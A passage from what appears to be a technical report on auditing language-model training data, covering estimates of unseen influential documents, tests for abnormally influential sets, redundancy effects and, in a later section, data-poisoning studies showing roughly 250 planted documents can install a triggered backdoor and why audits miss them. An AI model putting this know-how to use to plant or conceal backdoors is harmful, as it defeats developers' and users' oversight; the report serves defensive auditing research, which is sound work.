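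*Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026), which estimates deaths in the Gaza conflict, lists four assumptions behind the two-search formula: the population stays the same, every member has the same chance of being found by a given search, the searches are independent, and nobody makes mistakes when matching the results. With three or more searches, statisticians can allow pairs of searches to depend on each other, but they must still assume no interaction among all of them. Adding searches doesn't help estimate the number of documents that none of them can find.

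Matching errors usually push the estimate in the opposite direction. If the searches return different copies of the same text and the auditor doesn't match them, the overlap looks too small and the estimated total is too large. False positives also inflate the total. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* points out that when one list is perfect and only half of the entries on the other are correct, the basic formula gives twice the true total.

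An auditor also needs to know how much influence the missing documents have. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) describes the similar problem of estimating the number of deaths in shipwrecks that no source recorded. The simplest method multiplies the estimated number of missed shipwrecks by the average number of deaths in the recorded ones. Applied to an audit, this method would give the 20 missing documents a quarter of the influence of the 80 found. But both searches may have missed those 20 because they differ from the documents found, and when influence has a heavy tail, one missing document could have more influence than all 80 combined.

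### What has not appeared yet

The Good–Turing estimator needs only one sample. It estimates the missing mass, which is the chance that the next draw will be of a kind that the sample doesn't contain:

missing mass ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once / number of draws

If we set aside one draw, its kind is missing from the rest exactly when that kind appears only once in the whole sample. The fraction of draws whose kind appears only once therefore estimates how often a further draw would be of a new kind.

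For example, suppose an auditor draws 1,000 documents at random and sorts them by website. If 400 websites appear exactly once, the auditor can estimate that about 40 percent of the corpus comes from websites missing from the sample. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a bound under which this estimate is off by at most 16 percentage points, with 95 percent confidence. With 5 million draws, the maximum error falls to about 0.2 points.

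The estimate can be this precise only because, like a count of harmful documents, it leaves out influence. The 40 percent from unseen websites could account for nearly all of the influence or almost none. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), which studies how much a model can improve with better prompts, separately estimates how many useful changes remain unfound and how much they would help.

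Adding up the influence of the kinds seen once, instead of counting them, doesn't fix this if every document is its own kind. The weighted formula is then the same as the scaled-up sample total and has the same weakness.

### Missing mass under power laws

A heavy tail can make the missing mass easier to estimate. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (Ayed, Battiston and colleagues, 2018) gives a new proof that no estimator is reliable for every distribution when error is measured as a fraction of the true missing mass. The difficulty comes from light tails, where the frequencies of rare kinds fall so quickly that the missing mass is tiny. When the frequencies follow a power law, many kinds appear only once in the sample, and the Good–Turing estimator becomes accurate as the sample grows.

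This power law describes how common different kinds of text are, so it doesn't help with a heavy tail in influence.

A power law in frequencies also means that the missing mass shrinks slowly. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, studied the case where the frequency of the r-th most common item is proportional to 1/r^b. The combined share of items seen exactly once in n draws then falls in proportion to n^(1/b − 1). For words, they measured b at about 1.5 in a dataset of computer code and 1.1 in a dataset of stories. Cutting the share to a tenth takes 1,000 times as many draws when b is 1.5, and about 100 billion times as many when b is 1.1. Real collections have a finite number of items, so the share eventually falls faster.

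Replacing Good–Turing with a better formula helps only a little. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (Lee and Boehme, 2025) shows that the expected missing mass depends almost entirely on how many kinds appear in the sample once, twice, three times and so on. Lee and Boehme used a search algorithm to find a formula suited to each sample. When there were at least as many draws as kinds, these formulas beat Good–Turing in more than 93 percent of runs, and their average squared error was about 80 percent of Good–Turing's.

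### Near-copies and biased samples

Documents rarely repeat word for word, so an auditor may prefer to count near-copies. Feldman, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events*, prove that this works for any definition of similarity the auditor fixes in advance. If 700,000 of 5 million sampled documents have no near-copy elsewhere in the sample, about 14 percent of the corpus resembles nothing in the sample. Yi (2026), in *Good–Turing for neighborhoods*, studies a related quantity, the share of the corpus that resembles a document seen a given number of times. For documents seen once, the typical error with 100,000 draws is at most about 1.5 percentage points.

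The estimate can be wrong if the auditor defines the category after looking at the sample. For example, an auditor might define "dangerous" text to fit what the sample contains, then use the same sample to estimate how much dangerous text is missing. Feldman and colleagues prove that the usual estimate can then be inaccurate, even when the sample correctly measures how common the category is. It remains accurate if the possible categories are simple enough, or if the choice depends only weakly on the sample. The auditor could also draw a fresh sample after defining the category.

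Draws that depend on each other cause a different error. *Next-token functional estimation* (2026) gives an example in which every item appears at least twice in a row before a new one appears. If the runs are two or three items long, about 40 percent of draws are new items, but almost nothing in the sample appears exactly once, so Good–Turing puts that share near zero. An auditor who splits long articles into passages and samples neighboring passages together could undercount unseen articles for the same reason.

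A Good–Turing estimate also applies only to the process that produced the sample. If an auditor repeats a proxy search and keeps getting the same websites, the estimated missing mass will be close to zero. The search then has little left to find, but the corpus may still contain influential documents that the proxy ranks too low to select.

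## Testing whether a known set of documents is abnormally influential

Every audit has a highest-scoring document, so ranking first isn't suspicious in itself. The auditor needs to know whether that document has more influence than the top-ranked document would have by chance. Statisticians have recently developed a test for this in linear regression, which predicts an outcome by fitting a line or a similar formula to data.

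### A few points can overturn a conclusion

*An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (Broderick, Giordano and Meager, 2020) examines whether dropping a small fraction of a dataset, such as 1 percent, could reverse a study's conclusion. The most influential set of a given size is the group of points whose removal changes the result most. Finding it by checking every group is rarely practical. A dataset of 400 points has about a billion groups of four, so checking them all at one second each would take about 33 years.

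Broderick and colleagues compute an influence score for each data point, remove the points with the most extreme scores in the chosen direction, and run the analysis again. If the conclusion changes, they have proved that removing a small set of points can overturn it, though removing some other small set might still do so if it doesn't.

They applied this method to a trial of small business loans in Mexico with about 16,500 households. The original analysis estimated that access to loans lowered profits by $4.55 every two weeks, with a standard error of 5.88, so there was no clear effect. Removing one particular household changed the estimate to a gain of $0.40, and removing 15 changed it to a statistically significant gain of $7.03.

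Those households may have had nothing wrong with them. Broderick and colleagues also fitted the correct model to 5,000 points simulated from bell curves, so the data contained no errors or strange outliers. When the data were noisy enough, their method still predicted that dropping less than 1 percent of the points could reverse the slope's sign.

### Allowing for the choice of the largest

*Testing Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2025) provides a way to tell whether a set's influence is excessive. An ordinary significance test doesn't work because it treats the set as if the researcher had picked it at random.

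In slides for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, Konrad and Kuschnig use the most influential household in each of seven loan trials to illustrate the problem. Under a bell-curve assumption, a randomly chosen household in the Mexican trial would have a 0.000004 chance of being that influential. But the trial had 16,560 households, so the chance that at least one would be is about 6 or 7 percent. In Mongolia, the probability was 0.0017 for each of 961 households, so one or two such households would be expected. After adjusting for the number of households in each trial, none of the seven is significant at the 5 percent level.

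Multiplying by the number of candidates works poorly for sets because there are so many possible sets and they overlap. Konrad and Kuschnig instead derive the distribution of the largest influence directly.

### The exact influence of a set

They start with an exact formula for the change in a regression when a set S is removed. For a single slope, it is

influence of S = (sum of x × r over S) / (sum of x² over all the other points)

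where x is a point's value on the predictor and r is its residual, the vertical gap between the point and the line fitted to all the data. A set has a large influence if its points pull the line strongly in one direction, or if the remaining points do little to hold the line in place.

Suppose we fit a line through the origin to six points, four at (1, 1) and two at (4, 8). The fitted slope is 1.89, and each of the two distant points has a residual of 0.44. Removing one of them changes the slope by 1.78/20, or 0.09. Removing both changes it by 3.56/4, or 0.89. Each distant point hides the other's influence, which statisticians call masking. A standard influence function predicts a change of only 0.10 for the pair because it divides 3.56 by 36, the sum of x² over all six points.

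### The Fréchet and Gumbel limits

As the dataset grows, the distribution of the largest influence approaches one of two standard forms. With location l and scale s, the probability that the maximum is at most m is

Fréchet: exp(−((m − l)/s)^(−a))

Gumbel: exp(−e^(−(m − l)/s))

The Fréchet distribution applies when the set has a fixed size and the predictor or the residuals have a power-law tail. Its parameter a is the smaller of their two tail indices. With such a tail, one product x × r of a predictor value and its residual is often much larger than the rest, so the set's influence depends mostly on that product. If each of N products exceeds a high value m with probability c × m^(−a), the chance that none does is (1 − c × m^(−a))^N, which is approximately exp(−Nc × m^(−a)), the Fréchet form. This distribution has a power-law tail with the same index a, so very large maxima remain plausible.

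With light tails, the chance of exceeding m falls roughly exponentially as m increases, by a factor of about 2.7 for each additional s. The same calculation then gives the Gumbel form, and the maximum grows only slowly with the size of the dataset and rarely lands far above its typical value.

Konrad and Kuschnig also derive a Gumbel limit for sets that grow with the dataset but make up a shrinking fraction of it. The influence of such a set is a sum over many points, and by the central limit theorem, sums of many independent values with finite variance tend toward a bell curve. A bell curve has light tails even if the individual values don't.

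The argument is weaker for growing sets than for single points. The central limit theorem describes sums over points chosen without regard to their values, but the points in the most influential set are chosen because their values are large. The candidate sets also share points. Konrad and Kuschnig note in their slides that standard extreme value theory doesn't account for this dependence, and in their paper they leave a fuller treatment to future work.

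### Running the test

The test has five steps:

1. Choose the family. The researcher estimates the tail indices of the predictor and the residuals. If the tails are light or the set counts as growing, the Gumbel distribution applies. Otherwise, the Fréchet does.
2. Split the data. The researcher sets aside the suspicious set, divides the remaining points into blocks, and finds the largest influence in each block. These values are the block maxima.
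3. Fit the chosen distribution to the block maxima.
4. Correct for block size. The full dataset has more chances to produce an extreme value than a single block does. For the Gumbel distribution, the correction adds s × ln(M) to the location, where M is the number of blocks.
5. Compute the p-value, which is the probability that the corrected distribution gives a maximum at least as large as the observed influence.

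In one application, a pair of countries had an influence of 0.070. The fitted Gumbel distribution had a corrected location of 0.028 and a scale of 0.006, so the influence was seven scale units above the location, which gives a p-value of 1 − exp(−e^(−7)), or about 0.001. With ten blocks, omitting the correction would make this p-value about ten times too small.

Konrad and Kuschnig give the correction only for the Gumbel distribution. By the same reasoning, the Fréchet scale should be multiplied by M^(1/a), where M is the number of blocks and a is the tail index. With ten blocks, this factor is about 2 when a is 3.4 and about 6 when a is 1.28, so the p-value depends heavily on the estimated index when the tail is heavy.

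### Influential sets in real data

The pair of countries comes from a 2012 study by Nunn and Puga, which reported that rugged terrain is associated with lower incomes in most of the world but not in Africa. Later researchers found that this difference was no longer statistically significant after they removed the Seychelles and any one of four other African countries from the data.

Konrad and Kuschnig found excessive influence for the Seychelles alone (p < 0.001) and for its pairs with Eswatini (p < 0.001), Rwanda (p = 0.001) and the Comoros (p = 0.004). They did not find it for the pair with Lesotho (p = 0.216), although removing that pair also makes the finding insignificant. The Lesotho pair's p-value is sensitive to the fitted distribution. The fitted location was 0.036 for the Lesotho pair but 0.028 for the Rwanda pair, and with the distribution fitted for Rwanda, the Lesotho pair would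 have a p-value of about 0.05.

The table shows results from other datasets:

| Dataset | Points removed | Change in the estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston Housing: crime and house values | 6 of 506 | −0.108 to −0.035 | Excessive (p = 0.001) |
| Law School: coefficient for the race category "Other" | 77 of 20,800 | −0.041 to +0.112 | Within expected variation |
| Law School: same coefficient | 17 of 20,800 | −0.041 to −0.022 | Excessive (p = 0.019) |
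| Adult Income: coefficient for being male | 325 of 32,561 | 0.062 to 0.099, or to 0.021 with a different set | Both within expected variation |
| Sparrows: head and leg measurements | 1 of 1,295 | 0.011 to 0.219 | Excessive (p < 0.001) |

The Boston Housing test used a Fréchet distribution because the crime variable has a heavy tail, with an estimated tail index of about 3.4. Removing the six observations made a highly significant relationship insignificant.

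In the Law School data, removing the 77 points reversed the sign of the estimate and left it statistically significant. A change that large is within the range expected from the most influential 77 points, because the category included only 378 people and removing 77 can change its coefficient a great deal. Removing the 17 points only halved the estimate, which remained significant, but their influence was excessive for such a small set. Whether removing a set overturns a conclusion therefore doesn't show whether the set's influence is abnormal.

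Testing a whole group can also hide abnormally influential members. In a dataset on race and crime, four points together had unremarkable influence (p = 0.49) because their effects canceled out. Two of them had excessive influence as a pair (p < 0.001), and the other two did as well once the first pair was removed (p = 0.014).

The test doesn't show why a set is abnormal. For the sparrow, Konrad and Kuschnig suspect that someone swapped two adjacent measurements. They recommend investigating the cause before removing anything, since an unusual set may reflect a real difference within the population rather than an error. A researcher who tests several set sizes or coefficients has to correct for the number of tests.

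### Obstacles in neural networks

The formula and both limits apply to least-squares regression, including versions that penalize large coefficients. Konrad and Kuschnig also assume that predictors and residuals are independent. No equivalent result exists for language models, where even the true effect of removing a set is hard to define because training can produce many different models. In *Most Influential Subset Selection*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024) had to average the effect over five retrained networks in a test on a small image classifier.

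The closest test for neural networks is *f-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025), which measures how easily a set's effect can be distinguished from the random variation in training. The researchers added 50 biased instructions about Joe Biden to a fine-tuning dataset for Llama 3.1 8B, and *f-INE* ranked more than 60 percent of them in the most influential fifth of the data, compared with 44 percent under an existing method. But a document can have a clearly detectable effect without being more influential than the strongest document an auditor should expect, and *f-INE* doesn't test whether it is.

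The most influential set is also hard to find. In *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024) placed one extreme outlier among 1,000 ordinary points. The outlier changed the slope of the fitted line from about −1 to almost 1, but Broderick and colleagues' method selected an ordinary point as the most influential. The outlier had pulled the line so close to itself that its residual was tiny, and so was its influence score.

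A greedy search removes the most influential point, refits the model and repeats. It passed all of Huang and colleagues' realistic tests, but Hu and colleagues proved that it can fail even in linear regression, because it can't undo a bad early removal. Konrad and Kuschnig used a greedy search to find their block maxima. If such a search misses the most influential sets in the blocks, the estimate of the expected maximum will be too low and ordinary influence can appear excessive.

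*Finding Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2026) gives an algorithm that finds the exact set of data points with the most influence on a single regression coefficient. The algorithm guesses the maximum influence, uses the guess to score every point, selects the points with the top scores and updates the guess, repeating until the set stops changing. It found the most influential million points among a billion in about ten seconds. The method relies on a simple ratio in the regression formula, which neural networks lack.

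If an auditor assumes that document influences add up, the search is unnecessary, because the most influential set of 20 documents is the 20 with the highest scores. But this assumption ignores masking, so the auditor could miss a group like the two distant points in the example.

### Using the test in an audit

The test is easiest to adapt to a single document, although applying it to influence scores would extend the published theory. A heavier tail allows a document to be more dominant without counting as abnormal. Suppose that the 500 highest scores in the running example follow a power law with a tail index of 1.28. The highest score is then typically about 130 times the threshold, and by the Fréchet formula it would have to be about 1,300 times the threshold to be excessive at the 5 percent level. With an index of 2.28, which means a lighter tail, the highest score is typically 15 times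 the threshold and the cutoff is about 56 times.

If a document's influence is abnormally high, the document may not belong to the same population as the other high-scoring ones. The auditor should check whether the score is an error, and whether the document has many copies or was planted. If the influence is real, the auditor can count the document separately and leave it out of the tail fit. If the influence isn't abnormally high, the document is probably the strongest of many similar ones, and the auditor should expect to find others.

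The p-value doesn't measure how much influence the unseen documents have. If the highest score is at its typical level for the fitted power law, the p-value is about 0.63 for any tail index. But in the earlier example with measured lower scores, the undiscovered top share was 0.13 percent at an index of 2.28 and 12 percent at 1.1. An auditor who reported only that the top document was unremarkable would give the same reassurance in both cases.

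The test also can't detect a document that the auditor hasn't scored. In the corpus of 1,000 documents, an audit that misses the exceptional document would find no excessive influence.

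## Documents that matter only in groups or were planted

Every total and share so far assumes that influences add up, so that removing ten documents changes the model's behavior by the sum of their ten scores. Each also assumes that unseen documents resemble those in the sample, so that a curve fitted to the sample also describes the rest of the corpus. Redundant documents violate the first assumption and planted documents violate the second, often without any sign in the scores.

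### Two documents that hide each other

Suppose documents A and B contain the same dangerous instructions, and a model repeats those instructions if it trained on either one. Removing only one document doesn't change the behavior, but removing both ends it. An auditor who tests each removal separately therefore gives both documents a score of zero.

Now suppose that A contains the first half of the instructions and B the second half, so the model needs both. Removing either one ends the behavior, and each document gets the full credit. The table sets the behavior measure to 1 when the model gives the instructions and 0 when it doesn't:

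| | Either document is enough | Both documents are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of removing A alone | 0 | 1 |
| Effect of removing B alone | 0 | 1 |
| Sum of the two effects | 0 | 2 |
| Actual effect of removing both | 1 | 1 |

The estimated total is therefore too low when documents are redundant and too high when they depend on each other. Redundancy is the worse problem for an audit because redundant documents rank as low as unimportant text and never enter the tail fit. Documents that depend on each other rank high, so the auditor looks at them.

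The errors reverse for a model trained on neither document. Adding either redundant document produces the whole behavior, and adding only one of two necessary documents has no effect. Influence functions predict equal and opposite effects for adding and removing a document, so at least one of the two predictions must be wrong in these cases.

In *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026) divided the training data for a small model into 24 groups. By design, some groups taught the same step of a reasoning problem and could replace each other, while others taught different steps that the model had to combine. The researchers trained separate models on many different selections of groups, then fitted formulas to predict a model's performance from the groups it was trained on.

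A formula that added up the groups' contributions had a normalized error of 0.69 after 512 training runs and 0.67 after 1,024. When the formula allowed interactions between groups, the error fell from 0.19 to 0.07. Doubling the number of runs hardly helped the additive formula because its errors came from leaving out interactions. The interaction formula also better predicted the effect of removing all the groups that taught one step, but its error there was still about half the additive formula's.

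Interactions mattered less in more ordinary training. When Heidari and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on facts about sport and music, the additive formula explained 58 percent of the variation between selections, and the best interaction formula explained 73 percent. In a news-classification task, allowing interactions made little difference. Adding up influences may therefore approximate some behaviors reasonably well and others poorly. Finding out which takes many training runs and is feasible for only a few dozen groups.

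### How well summed scores predict group effects

In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) ran the first large test of whether the summed influence of a group of training examples predicts the effect of retraining without them. They used logistic regression on five datasets, with 1,700 groups per dataset. Each group contained 0.25 to 25 percent of the training examples, and many were chosen so that their examples were as similar or as influential as possible. The rank correlations between summed influence and actual effect were encouraging, at 0.89 to 0.99, but the sums usually understated the effects, sometimes by a lot.

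An auditor could use such sums to decide which groups to investigate, but not to calculate shares. Koh and colleagues also proved that neither the high correlation nor the underestimation is guaranteed.

Later results were less encouraging. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, tested groups of very similar examples on six combinations of dataset and model, the largest being a small image classifier. The correlation between summed influence and the results of retraining ranged from strong to almost zero. They point out that additivity comes from the approximation rather than from retraining itself. The usual formula uses the same gradient of the behavior measure no matter how far the model moves.

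The correction accounts for how that gradient changes as the model's parameters change, which adds a term for every pair of documents in the group. It raised the correlation by up to 0.67. The auditor can calculate the correction for a whole group without going through the pairs, but must store a long list of numbers for each document instead of a single score.

Heo and colleagues also found signs of redundancy in the fine-tuning data for a large language model, Llama 3.1 8B. They fine-tuned the model on different selections of 5 percent of about 270,000 examples and compared the results on seven tests. Random selection gave an average score of 63.0. Choosing the examples with the highest individual influence gave only 57.3, while the method that penalized overlap gave 66.9. The top-ranked examples were individually useful, but the model apparently learned much the same things from them.

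Simple scores remain popular because an auditor can compute them once and reuse them for groups of any size, as *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) notes.

### When a behavior needs a minimum number of documents

Some behaviors may appear only after a model has seen enough examples. *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) shows that in such cases, the influence of a group of examples can exceed the sum of its members' influences by a factor that grows exponentially with the group's size.

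Suppose a behavior appears when the training data include more than half of ten special documents, and each document has a 90 percent chance of being included. Adding or removing one document changes the behavior only if exactly five of the other nine are present, which happens 0.7 percent of the time. That is each document's average influence, and the ten influences add up to about 0.07. Removing all ten documents almost always ends the behavior, so the group's effect is about 13 times the sum. With 20 documents, it is about 1,600 times the sum.

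Choosing a different measure of behavior can remove part of this problem. Saunshi and colleagues show that influences add up exactly in a smooth version of their example if the researcher measures log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), instead of the probability p. Log-odds and log-probability are nearly the same for a rare reply, so the usual measure works well there, but they are very different for a reply that the model almost always gives.

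Suppose the model gives a reply 99.9 percent of the time, and each of ten documents adds 1 to its log-odds. Removing one document lowers the log-probability by only 0.0017, because the reply is still almost certain. Removing all ten lowers it by 3.1, about 180 times the sum of the ten individual effects. An auditor who studies a frequent behavior should therefore use log-odds. But no measure makes the effects add up when either of two documents is enough alone, because the second has no effect once the first is present.

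### Near-duplicates lower each other's scores

Copied text is a common source of redundancy. In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) measured its effect by retraining. They fine-tuned 1,000 copies of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, each on a random half of 1,500 question-and-answer records. Of these, 1,000 were unique, and the other 500 consisted of 100 questions with five nearly identical answers each.

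The researchers measured how much training on a record improved the model's prediction of that record. The average improvement was 1.41 for unique records and 0.50 for records with near-duplicates. Yet the models reproduced the near-duplicated answers much more closely, with an average similarity score of 0.36 compared with 0.07. The models had learned the text well from all the copies together, so any one copy made less difference.

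The same thing should happen with influence functions. A model that has seen a passage many times predicts it well, so the gradient of the loss on each copy is small, which makes each copy's score small too. In the running example, if a passage has 1,000 near-copies, about five will be in the sample, and all of them might score far below the threshold. The auditor would then count them as ordinary documents, even if deleting all 1,000 would end the behavior.

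Hu and colleagues, in their work on influential subsets, give an exact formula for linear regression. If a point has c copies, each with leverage h, then

effect of removing all copies / effect of removing one = c(1 − h)/(1 − ch)

The ratio is always greater than c. With ten copies and a leverage of 0.09 each, the ratio is 91, so adding up the single-removal effects would give about a ninth of the true effect. The ratio grows without limit as ch approaches 1, where the model's fit to the text depends almost entirely on the copies.

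Meeus and colleagues also found that, for a unique record, the strongest influence on the model's prediction was on average nine times the second strongest. For a record with near-duplicates, it was only 1.3 times as strong. An auditor who finds several similar documents with nearly equal influence scores should suspect that the group matters more than the scores indicate.

### About 250 planted documents at every size

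A backdoor is a hidden behavior that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues studied how many planted documents it takes to install a backdoor during pretraining. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens. The planted documents taught the models to produce gibberish after the trigger.

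The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 planted documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the training tokens for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 percent for the 13-billion-parameter model. The backdoor still worked in the largest models, even though they were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in other experiments. When they continued pretraining a 6.9-billion-parameter model, the number of planted examples largely determined whether it learned to switch from English to German after a trigger. When they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect.

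The figure of 250 documents comes from tests of one simple and fairly harmless behavior. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they studied a narrow set of backdoors, that more complex behaviors may need more documents, and that they did not test whether pretraining backdoors survive realistic safety training.

*SilentCall* (2026) suggests that complex behaviors need more than 250 planted examples. It describes 161 fine-tuning runs meant to plant a hidden action in a 4-billion-parameter AI agent. No run with fewer than 750 planted examples succeeded, even when they made up 49 percent of the data, and success became common at about 1,000. The number of examples again mattered more than their share of the data.

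In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a harmful command during pretraining, then trained the models as agents on clean data. When planted text made up 0.1 percent of a 100-billion-token corpus, a 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts for 93 percent of prompts with one kind of trigger and about 10 percent with another. In separate single runs with the second kind, reducing the planted text to 2,500 documents lowered the rate from 20 to 1.4 percent. The backdoor was weak even though it used ten times as many documents as Souly and colleagues needed. The rates rose with model size in every configuration, so results from these small models may understate the risk to larger ones.

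In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026), corrupted training text made models worse at predicting clean text, and the damage grew as a power of the fraction of text that was corrupted. A few hundred documents in a huge corpus should therefore have almost no effect on a model's overall quality, even if they are enough to install a backdoor.

### Why the fitted tail doesn't cover planted documents

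In the running example, the 250 documents are one in every 4 million in the corpus. If the corpus grew to 10 billion documents and the auditor still scored 5 million, the chance of missing all 250 would rise from about 29 to 88 percent. The number of documents needed for a backdoor would stay about the same, so the auditor would have to score ten times as many documents to keep the same chance of finding at least one of the 250.

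Scoring every document wouldn't solve the problem if the auditor didn't know the trigger. Without it, a backdoored model behaves normally, and the planted documents may have almost no influence on the reply. In the agent experiments, the backdoored models issued the command in at most 0.06 percent of samples without the trigger, and they did about as well as clean models on ability tests. An auditor who suspects a particular harmful reply could score documents for their influence on it without the trigger, in case the planted ones make it slightly more likely, but a well-hidden backdoor would have little measurable effect.

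An auditor who knows the trigger can score documents for their influence on the triggered behavior, but extrapolating from those scores to undiscovered documents still fails. The fitted tail describes how ordinary writing affects the model, whereas a person decides how many documents to plant and what to put in them. In the earlier example, the auditor estimated an undiscovered top share of 2.6 percent. If 250 planted documents held half of the total influence and the audit sampled none of them, the estimate would still be 2.6 percent.

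Planted documents are probably redundant. Since 249 would work about as well as 250, removing one should change almost nothing, and its score could be small even with the right trigger. In that case, a test for abnormal influence would miss it. If influences were additive, a planted document in the sample would be obvious, because each of the 250 would score about 18,000 times the threshold, while the highest ordinary score would typically be about 130 times the threshold.

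### Grouping documents before or after sampling

One possible remedy is to group similar documents into clusters and treat each cluster as a unit, which would reveal redundancy among near-copies. It is better to draw individual documents at random and then retrieve the cluster around each one than to sample whole clusters. Sampling whole clusters has the same drawback as sampling whole files, because the planted documents may all be in one that the auditor doesn't draw. Drawing individual documents keeps the chance of reaching the planted group at 71 percent, and the auditor can then examine the group as a whole.

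Planted documents don't have to resemble each other, and neither do documents that affect the model's behavior only in combination. The auditor can't check every possible group because there are far too many, and can't narrow the search to high-scoring documents because redundant ones may all have low scores.

An auditor who finds a suspicious group and adds up its documents' scores repeats the original mistake. Heo and colleagues' correction is an improvement, but they tested it against retraining only on small models. Training smaller models with and without the group would take less compute than retraining the full-sized model, though the results might not hold for the larger model.

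### Checking sources

An auditor could also score whole sources, such as websites, which are far fewer than documents. A source's size can be a poor guide to its importance. In a dataset of 393,000 language examples written by paid workers, Koh and colleagues found no correlation between how many examples a worker wrote and that worker's total influence.

Source checks work best when planted text comes from a few places. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) finds that planted text can reach training collections through many ordinary web pages, and that quality filters don't appear to single it out. Each page may belong to an otherwise reputable source.

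Filters also have to be very thorough when a fixed number of documents is enough to plant a behavior. A filter that catches 90 percent of 2,500 planted documents leaves 250, which was enough to create the simple backdoor at every model size tested.

### Whether later training removes a backdoor

Later training sometimes weakens a backdoor enough to make its source less important. Souly and colleagues found that further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, and that training aimed at the behavior worked much faster. The backdoor almost disappeared after they trained the 6.9-billion-parameter model on 2,000 examples in which it answered German questions in English. For a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that had acquired the backdoor in fine-tuning, 100 such examples lowered the backdoor's success rate to below 30 percent.

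The agent backdoor was much more persistent. With the most effective trigger, the largest model's rate was 92 percent after the first stage of clean training, 91 percent after the second and 93 percent after the third. One likely reason is that Souly and colleagues' corrective examples directly opposed the planted behavior, while the agents' clean training taught general skills and safety. Developers can't write such corrective examples for a backdoor they don't know about.

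*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* therefore recommends checking an agent's actions before they run, for example by requiring human approval for risky commands. This can stop a harmful command even if nobody has found the trigger or the documents that taught it.

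## What a data audit can certify

How an auditor words a result determines how many assumptions it requires. A statement that a search found nothing requires none, because it makes no claim about text outside the search. A limit on how many documents of a recognizable type the corpus contains requires few, and an estimate of the undiscovered top share requires many more.

### Claims from strongest to weakest

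| Claim | Access | Sampling record | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The corpus contains fewer than 600 documents of a given type, with 95 percent confidence | A complete list of the training documents and the text of those drawn | The method of drawing, the number drawn, any unreadable documents, and a definition of the type written in advance | The draw was random, and reviewers recognize the type or have a known error rate |
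| Documents stronger than any in the sample hold 1.4 to 5.9 percent of the positive influence, if the tail is a power law | All of the above, plus the model's parameters | All of the above, plus the scores, every threshold tried, and the treatment of near-copies and suspicious scores | The highest scores are accurate, influences add up, and unseen documents continue the pattern |
| The search found nothing | Whatever the auditor had | What the auditor looked for, and where | None |

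The limit of 600 comes from the rule of three, which applies when a sample has no hits. The limit is higher if reviewers miss some of the documents they are looking for. With 40 hits, as in the earlier example of harmful text, the auditor could report a 95 percent interval of about 5,700 to 10,900 documents.

A data audit can certify claims about a type of document that readers can recognize, such as instructions for making a nerve agent. It can't do this for "documents that make the model dangerous", because readers can't tell from a document's text how it influences the model.

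The claim also depends on who controls the list. If a developer hands over 5 million documents and describes them as random, the auditor has to take the developer's word for it. To reduce this reliance on trust, the developer can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the complete list before the auditor chooses the random numbers used to select documents. The developer then can't change the list without changing the fingerprint, although the auditor still needs training records to confirm that the model learned from those documents.

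The weakest claim an audit can certify is that the search found nothing, because this is true however poor the search was. An auditor who read only ten documents could make it. The claim is much more useful when the search was complete for something specific. For example, an auditor who compares every document with a list of 1,000 known passages and finds no match can certify that the corpus contains no exact copy of any of them.

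For the running example with measured lower scores, a careful finding might read:

The auditors scored a random sample of 5 million of the corpus's 1 billion documents for their influence on the reply. If the highest influences follow a power law, documents more influential than any in the sample account for between 1.4 and 5.9 percent of the total positive influence (95 percent interval). If the tail is instead lognormal, which the data can't rule out, their share is about 0.9 percent. These estimates don't cover planted documents or documents that affect the reply only in groups.

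The same data do not support the claim that "the audit shows with 95 percent confidence that undiscovered documents account for less than 6 percent of the behavior." Most readers would take "undiscovered documents" to mean all the unscored ones, which hold about 99.5 percent of the influence. The confidence level is also wrong, because a claim made with 95 percent confidence should be false in at most 5 percent of audits, whatever the corpus contains. If 250 planted documents held half of the influence, 29 percent of audits would sample none of them and could lead to the same false claim.

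### The audit of LAION-5B

LAION-5B is a public dataset of links to web images, with captions, that developers used to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. LAION (2023), the nonprofit that built it, reported that its datasets contained more than 5.85 billion entries. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, searched LAION-5B for child sexual abuse material on behalf of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group.

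Thiel told Tech Policy Press that the project began after an outside party reported problematic content in the dataset and couldn't get anyone to act. The researchers submitted links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares an image's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. They also used exact file matching, automatic classifiers and a search for images similar to earlier matches. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers didn't view the material themselves, and a child-protection organization confirmed matches where possible.

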